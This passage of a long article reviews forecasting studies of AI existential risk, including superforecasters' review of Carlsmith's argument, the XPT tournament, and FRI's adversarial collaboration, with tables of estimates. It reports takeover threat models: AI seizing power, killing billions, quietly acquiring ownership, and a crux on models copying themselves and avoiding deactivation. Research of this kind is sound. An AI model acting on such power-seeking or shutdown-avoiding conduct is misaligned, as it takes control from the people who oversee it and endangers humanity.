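| Forecaster | Product of their six figures | Total they gave |
|---|---|---|
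| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

A fair comparison isn't possible for the other four, because the answers are rough or missing, or the figures are averages. The forecaster who wrote "20% or around 0%" had given the premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.0002%, so the 20% answer was far above the product.

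Three of the four totals in the table are higher than the product, in one case by a factor of about 700. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the format lowers estimates, and Kokotajlo's earlier review fits the same pattern. But the comparison doesn't show which number is better. AI expert 4 might have set the conditional probabilities too low, or might have kept a general feeling of about 5% even though a closer look at the steps didn't support it. Some people may also have included catastrophes outside the six premises, although the survey asked them not to.

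If the format did bias the superforecasters, their median total of 1% is probably too low, like the product, because so many of their totals match the product of their own answers. The 6% for loss of control by 2200 avoids this problem because it comes from a question without stages, but its later date makes it a poor check on the 1%.

The project supports the conclusion that these superforecasters considered the catastrophe Carlsmith describes less likely than he did. It does not establish whether they thought it five or twenty-five times less likely, and that difference might matter to a funder choosing between causes.

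### Carlsmith's small update

Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat. The written reviews had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the superforecasters' estimates when he didn't find their arguments persuasive, especially on long-run questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had considered AI risk were less worried than he was.

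Carlsmith recognized a weakness in relying on the written arguments, because much of the disagreement might be about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already know. He thought successful forecasters might have their greatest advantage in this kind of weighing. A good forecaster might therefore write an ordinary review and still give a better number than someone with a more impressive argument. Taking the median of many forecasts makes this more likely, since it can combine small judgments that no single review explains. Someone who finds the reviews weak has a reason to update less on the forecasts, but on Carlsmith's own account that is a poor reason not to update at all.

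He also conceded that he could not treat the result as irrelevant. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, or more confident in his view, then lower numbers must make him at least somewhat less worried or confident. A person's probability before seeing a result has to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

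Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carlsmith put the risk at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did. If a higher result would have raised his estimate to 14%, a lower one must reduce it to 9%, because

0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% = 10%

If Carlsmith had thought the two results equally likely, the lower one would have to reduce his estimate to 6%. He had not written down a forecast, but he believed he would have expected the superforecasters to be less worried. This supports a small update, though people easily believe they expected something once it has happened. The size of the gap also matters, since someone who expected 3% should still react to 1%.

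Carlsmith grouped the project with other evidence that made him more skeptical of his own reasoning. He noted that market prices and the views of academic economists generally seem to imply a lower probability of explosive growth from AI than he gives. He also cited the XPT, in which superforecasters' estimates stayed below the experts' after months of debate, and concluded that superforecasters tend to give lower numbers than his even when they engage with the arguments in some depth. A tournament participant disputed this in a LessWrong comment, reporting that their group had hardly argued. That complaint applies less to the Good Judgment project, because its reviewers had to respond to a detailed argument premise by premise.

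The post received 114 points on the EA Forum but only two comments from people. In one, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano corrected an automated summary that said superforecasters gave alignment difficulty a lower probability than Carlsmith did, when they had given it a higher one. The other commenter, David Mathers, thought the project deserved much more attention. He described it as a mostly outside check on the large EA organizations' views about how best to use the movement's resources, though he added that some of the superforecasters might have been effective altruists themselves. A commenter on LessWrong asked how the superforecasters had justified such low figures for the fourth and fifth premises, the two that would do most to settle the disagreement.

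## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT produced a much fuller record of why superforecasters expect people to survive advanced AI. While Good Judgment's reviewers worked through Carlsmith's premises, the XPT's participants argued directly with experts and wrote more than five million words about AI and other threats to humanity.

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on biological risks. Hadshar reverses the two numbers but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the Institute's count must be right. The experts came from several fields. Only about 30 specialized in AI, and the expert medians for AI are based on their forecasts.

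### Four stages and two ways of scoring

Karger described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and people revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

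Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and FRI offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each participant also received a random selection from a set of 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more.

For questions that would resolve by 2030, FRI could wait for the answer and apply an ordinary scoring rule. That doesn't work for questions that resolve in 2100, because most participants will be dead by then, and if AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to pay the accurate forecasters.

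FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Each person gave their own probability and predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. People whose predictions came closest to those groups' answers scored highest.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict other participants' answers can reward careful work. If the others are trying to find the truth, someone who studies the question will usually predict their answers better than someone who guesses. But the method can also reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to put the risk at 20% but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5%. She can expect a better score for predicting 0.5%, and her reasons won't help her score unless she can persuade others. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than many of the others, thought the rule might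 discourage people from using evidence that is hard to put into words or check. He also thought the rewards were small enough that many participants may have just tried to be accurate.

### The estimates for AI

The table gives the median for each group and for the fifth of its members who did best at reciprocal scoring. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

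| Group | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts (about 30) | 0.35% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

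In relative terms, the two groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Individual superforecasters differed far more among themselves, with first answers for 2030 ranging from zero to 21.9%.

The best scorers in both groups were less worried than their colleagues. Among the best-scoring experts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among experts overall. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the world, this is a reason to favor the lower figures. Some evidence supports this link for short-run questions, but Hadshar points out that nobody knows whether it holds over decades. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting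 other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may just know how their friends think. The 0.24% median also comes from only five experts.

The scoring may also have penalized worried participants for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. If participants generally assumed that others thought as they did, those with high estimates would score badly because most answers were low, regardless of who was right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best-scoring superforecasters gave estimates of extinction risk well below their own group's median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that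 the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that have resolved so far.

The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. On these medians, about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes. So they did think AI was unusually likely to kill everyone if it killed a tenth of humanity.

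Superforecasters and experts both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger takes their agreement on risks with a historical base rate as a sign that experts don't exaggerate every danger. However, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

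### Assuming AGI, and dividing the money

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. In the tournament itself, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, so Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples their estimate. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

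This comparison may mislead because the two questions were worded differently. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey question was about human extinction and did not name a cause. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all the experts. Anyone who took the survey question literally could have given the same answer with or without AGI. If people instead assumed that the question was about AI, which is quite possible in a survey about AGI, the increase is real.

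FRI also asked participants how they would divide three resources among efforts to reduce catastrophic risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Both groups answered all three questions before and after the tournament. AI received the largest share every time except in the superforecasters' final division of the $50 billion, where nuclear risk came first and AI second.

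These answers are consistent with a low estimate of AI risk. Someone may think that nuclear weapons deserve more money overall but that the next dollar should go to AI, because AI has received too little of what it deserves. Readers therefore can't infer from the superforecasters' 0.38% that work on AI risk is a waste of money, since most of those forecasters apparently didn't think so.

### Why the superforecasters expected people to survive

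The teams summarized their arguments in writing, and Hadshar collected the main ones. Karger warns that research assistants had to reduce an enormous amount of text to a few themes, so the summaries show which arguments came up but not how much each one changed anyone's estimate.

Much of the skeptical case was about logistics. Skeptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the great effort of finding and killing them. People would also defend themselves, possibly with the help of other AI systems, and an AI that wanted more resources might look in space. The more worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies not yet invented. It might not need to hunt anyone down if it used up what people need to live, or cooled the planet to suit its machines. It could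 also keep trying until it succeeded.

The logistical argument is a good one against extinction as the XPT defined it, which was fewer than 5,000 survivors, or fewer than one person in 1.6 million from a world population of eight billion. The argument is much weaker against AI killing 10% of humanity. The superforecasters gave that a probability of only 2.13%, so they must have had other reasons to think it unlikely.

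Skeptics expected society to respond to the risk. They thought people would keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious, and that regulation would work. They also pointed out that the field of AI safety was growing and that AI systems could help with it. Worried participants answered that companies would hand over control to AI because it was much more efficient, that safety research was falling behind AI development, and that people might get only a few chances to align very capable systems. This resembles the disagreement over Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, where Good Judgment's superforecasters also expected people to contain the damage.

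Another reason was that many superforecasters, according to McCluskey, saw the AI progress of 2022 as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could understand this view, because someone who follows AI through news headlines sees 75 years of exaggeration, with the great breakthrough always about 30 years away. Industries also rarely switch from overstating their progress to understating it. He thought the AI industry had made that switch, but in 2022 he had little evidence to show people. The skeptics also recalled that technologies such as the internet had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted.

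This history is a stronger reason to distrust confident dates for advanced AI than to expect advanced AI to be harmless. The superforecasters expected technical progress to continue. Their median date for an AI system that passes a long list of ability tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts, and they expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050. The groups differed much more about how such systems would affect the world. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters seem to have pictured very capable machines that society would absorb gradually, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

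FRI stopped collecting forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the skeptics made their estimates before most people had used a capable language model.

### Who took part

About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people already worried about AI are more likely to go to such meetups, these experts' median forecasts are probably higher than those of experts in general. The 42% figure is for all 80 experts, however, and may not hold for the 30 or so who specialized in AI.

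Other selection effects could have raised or lowered the estimates. Karger said that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He also said that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and expected to find the questions dull. Their absence would make the superforecasters' medians slightly too high. He worries less about selection bias among the experts, because their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys. But those surveys also relied on volunteers, so they could have the same bias.

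Experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters, 51% against 19%. One reader of FRI's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, whereas superforecasters enter long tournaments as an ordinary hobby. This is plausible but untested. The dropouts also left the experts outnumbered. The compulsory question about AI extinction drew answers from 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts, and one optional question about AI training drew answers from 33 superforecasters and only two AI experts. McCluskey suspected that being outnumbered put mild social pressure on the AI experts.

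Some participants doubted that the "expert" and "superforecaster" labels were meaningful. FRI classified experts by their publications and work history, but McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. Another participant complained that most of the participants worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the best critics of their view. A third believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, although they had no record as one. If FRI misclassified many people, the true gap between experts and superforecasters could be larger or smaller than the published one.

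### Anchors at 5% and at one in 15 million

FRI gave participants background reading that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One critic suspected that the experts had stayed close to 5% because they kept seeing it, and that superforecasters were better at resisting this influence and at noticing that most of the estimates came from people connected with EA.

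The experts' medians of 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe don't match 5% very closely. A participant who put extinction at 22% thought people treated the list's estimates by Ord and Carlsmith as the most pessimistic a sensible person could hold, and didn't want to go above them. If both accounts are right, the list raised some of the lowest answers and lowered some of the highest, so the disagreement would have been even wider without it. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own numbers, in which case the problems of multiplying stages would affect the XPT too.

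FRI's separate survey of the public provides the best evidence that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing a different set of example probabilities, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Since both the format and the examples changed, the survey doesn't show which mattered more.

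An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, said the size of the format effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the estimates a great deal. Both groups used the same format, so the effect doesn't obviously explain their disagreement, but it makes it hard to put much trust in the absolute level of either group's figures.

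### Months of debate with little movement

Participants' accounts suggest the debate was often poor. In one group only about a third of the members joined the discussion, and one of them held that humanity can't go extinct unless God decides to end the world. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Someone else gave a number below 100 when asked how many humans would be born in the future.

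Even people who wanted to argue found it difficult. Damien Laird had changed his mind in many good conversations, but couldn't recall ever doing so in a comment thread with delayed replies. During the tournament he kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Another participant had a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames. This participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning.

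McCluskey thought the discussion was fairly productive for the first couple of weeks and then dragged on for most of three months. The organizers encouraged participants to spread their attention widely across 59 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He never found a way to get the skeptics to look at recent progress closely enough to understand why he disagreed with them. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the man came to see the problem as solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had similar objections that they never discussed.

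This is one side's account of the other, and skeptics could say the same about worried people who had not read the best critics of their view. One expert did report persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, sometimes just by clarifying what a question meant. But according to McCluskey, the superforecasters as a whole became more skeptical about AI during the debate, and the limited convergence came from AI experts lowering their estimates.

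Karger and colleagues offer an explanation other than bad software. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. They support this with the finding that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those forecasters sincerely think the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet. Skeptics face the same temptation, because their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

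### The gap with Samotsvety

Samotsvety published a 25% probability of AI takeover by 2100 while the XPT was still running. The XPT's superforecasters gave only a 2.13% probability of an AI catastrophe. The gap is unlikely to be due to a lack of forecasting skill at Samotsvety, since four of its eleven forecasters were superforecasters by 2023.

An AI takeover differs from extinction because it need not kill anyone, and many of the superforecasters' arguments were about how hard it is to kill people. But Good Judgment's superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070, gave only a 6% chance of the broader outcome of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction on the same assumption. Including outcomes other than extinction therefore seems to double superforecasters' estimates at most, whereas Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of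 an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

The groups also disagreed about timing. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Samotsvety, using almost the same definition, gave it a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. If Samotsvety would have said about 55% for 2070, its probability of AGI by then was roughly four times the superforecasters', and its probability that AGI would end in catastrophe was about six times theirs. Timing may matter less than this suggests, because Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 under another definition.

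Samotsvety's members had discussed Carlsmith's report together, while the XPT's participants had to divide their time among dozens of questions. But Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed the same report in detail and still put the risk at 1% by 2070, so studying the argument for longer evidently doesn't lead every skilled forecaster to a high estimate.

Knowledge of AI doesn't explain Samotsvety's higher estimate any better. About five of its eleven members had some AI expertise. The XPT's AI experts presumably had more, though McCluskey doubted it, and they put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%, well below Samotsvety's 25% for takeover.

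Ties to EA best match the order of the estimates. The superforecasters had the fewest ties and gave 2.13%, while the XPT's experts, many of whom had been to an EA meetup, gave 12%. Samotsvety's five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining gave 14%, and the whole team gave 25%. But worry about AI may also lead people to EA. A cleaner test would compare XPT superforecasters who had attended an EA meetup with those who had not, since they answered the same questions under the same rules, but only about eight of the 89 superforecasters (9%) had attended one.

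## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and the concerned

The XPT's long debate changed few minds, but the discussion was often poor, and better discussion might have changed more. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 22 participants discussed only AI, with help from moderators. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

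### Who took part and how far they moved

FRI recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had either explained their forecasts well or impressed other participants. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. FRI expected each member of this group to put the risk above 10%. Because FRI chose people who disagreed, the groups' medians don't show what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe.

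Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls, in which the two people summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The skeptics also read essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project therefore tested whether the concerned group could persuade the skeptics more thoroughly than it tested the reverse.

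Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, which is how their median could rise while their mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited the attention that governments and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the news may well have changed more minds than the debate did. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of this attention. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential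 catastrophe to AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

Small movements like these are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried the method reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. FRI's participants also faced the unusual difficulty that most of the evidence they were looking for would not exist until around 2030.

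### The takeovers that FRI's definition leaves out

FRI defined "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people were alive.

A commenter named Ryan objected to this definition under *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the institute's summary on the EA Forum. He thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he expected the economy to grow enormously and the AI systems to keep some people alive. AI systems might, for example, kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. Or they might gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end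 up owning nearly everything. Humanity would lose control of its future in both cases, but neither would count as a catastrophe under the definition. Ryan accepted that people could disagree about how bad the peaceful version would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) replied that it had wanted something closer to Ord's broader definition, but could not turn ideas like a permanent dystopia into a question with a clear answer. Its worried advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. FRI had also asked about a broader outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic put the probability at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

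These answers show that the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The skeptics' 1% is about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, so the definition did matter to them, but the gap between the groups remained very large. But the reply doesn't fully answer Ryan, because a peaceful takeover would not kill 60% of humanity either. If his four-to-one ratio applied to the skeptics, their 0.12% would become about 0.5%. To reach even the concerned group's 20%, they would have to think that takeovers in general were more than 150 times as likely as the catastrophes FRI counted. FRI did not ask them how likely they thought takeovers were, and has acknowledged that it needs better questions about takeover.

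### Whether the groups understood each other

Some readers of the XPT's results had suspected that the two sides did not understand each other's arguments. To test this, FRI asked everyone at the end of the project to name the three best arguments from each side. Rosenberg and colleagues then grouped the answers into themes and compared each side's own arguments with the other side's summary of them.

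| Argument | Who made it | Is it a theme in the other side's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100 | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is very hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm people on a large scale | Skeptics | No |
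| Dangerous enough AI will take longer than 2100 | Skeptics | No |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is improving quickly | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources | Concerned | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard problem | Concerned | Yes |
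| Competition makes developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Nine of the twelve arguments appear on both lists, which is good evidence that the participants had listened to each other. Blake, a skeptic (participants' names are aliases), even wrote from an opponent's point of view and complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Both groups' summaries had important omissions, however. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith, and it reverses the skeptics' own main argument. The omission may be excusable, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one person who gave it as a top argument in the survey. The concerned group's summary has no theme about timing, though one member said the skeptics'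 most helpful point was how long it could take to build AI into the economy.

The survey shows only that people could list the other side's arguments in a sentence or two. Rosenberg and colleagues judged for themselves how closely the two groups' summaries matched, and reported no scoring. A harder test would mix summaries from both groups and ask people to pick out those written by their own side. FRI didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, but some volunteered that it had not. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary, which fits it better than the "strong" in their conclusion.

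### How FRI scored a crux

The groups might also have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. In that case, events by 2030 should bring them closer together. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated the chance of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the risk if it did not happen.

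A crux received two kinds of score, one of which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the project's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic called Eve. Eve put the existential risk at 3% and the chance of AI-assisted cyberattacks that cause great harm at 15%. If the attacks happened, Eve would still put the risk at 3%, so the question scores zero.

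The other score measures how much learning the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question by this measure was about METR, a group then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the middle pair in the researchers' ranking of all 121 possible pairs.

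| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential risk by 2100, before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of the pair's odds gives a combined 22.17% chance that evaluators find the abilities. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives

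0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. The small difference probably arises because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the project's best crux should narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about one point.

If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more. They expect to move closer only because both think evaluators probably won't find these abilities, and that result would reassure Yael. Evaluators could find the abilities at any time, but the question can't resolve "no" until the deadline at the end of 2030.

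Blake was unusual among the skeptics. The median skeptic gave the discovery only a 1% chance, but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would leave their risk estimate at 25%, because some in that group thought the discovery would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that evaluators could catch the problem in time. James, a skeptic, doubted that it would mean much, since the AI might have only weak versions of these abilities and the discovery would push people to build better safeguards.

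### What else might change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers to the METR question and four others. At the start, the median estimate of existential risk was 0.10% among the skeptics and 25% among the concerned.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics | Risk if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
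| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with a higher threshold for harm | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If the named alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. Someone may reasonably assume that people whose judgment they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, so these answers don't have to reflect blind loyalty. But the groups disagree about whose judgment to trust, as well as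 about AI.

Faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests of AI systems, and greater political division over AI are popular topics, but none would change the median estimate in either group. Another question asked whether AI would forecast more accurately in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters. The concerned gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, FRI reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters. However, the median skeptic expects to raise their estimate of the risk only to 0.2% if AI passes the project's test in 2030.

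The skeptics' low starting estimate limits how much any question can be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. FRI also scored the questions one at a time and never asked what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The groups might therefore converge by much more than 5% by 2030, even though no single question is expected to bring them that much closer.

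People may also be unable to predict their own reactions. When concerned participants had about ten minutes to consider the two AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if both happened was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, below their initial 25%. One participant said 90% and another 6%. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because governments were paying more attention.

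### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed more about the long run. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

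| When severe harm from AI occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours highlighted that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This is true only if catastrophe is defined broadly, since some of these outcomes would leave everyone alive.

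The groups agree partly because the question counts more outcomes and partly because it looks further ahead. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Its estimate for severe harm by the same date was less than five times as high, but the gap in percentage points was larger, at 27 rather than 20, so the groups still disagreed sharply about this century. Extending the period for severe harm to a thousand years reduced the gap to 10 points.

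The two groups disagreed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not regard displacement as bad, so these dates are not forecasts of disaster.

The skeptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought humans would remain in charge for another 350 years, which is puzzling. Rosenberg and colleagues studied the skeptics' explanations and called three skeptics to ask about this. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would master physical work more slowly than mental work. They also thought AI might remain a tool, or that people and machines might gradually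 merge. Their median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. These reasons could easily explain a delay of decades, but it is harder to see why they would hold for centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap between the two dates as a question for further research.

The groups also gave very different long-run forecasts of economic growth. The concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Even if the groups agreed about growth, much of their disagreement about existential risk would remain, because participants differed on what such growth would mean for it. Ten of the 22 said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four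 said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that more dangerous AI was on its way.

### Different attitudes to long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement is about how to reason about the future. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about it tend to fail. One of them, Blake, told an opponent that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. Another skeptic, Gus, was wary of thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. The concerned participants put more weight on arguments with several logical steps. Many of them thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a useful guide.

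A concerned participant called Teshi described the two styles of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, as Carlsmith did, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival, as Soares did.

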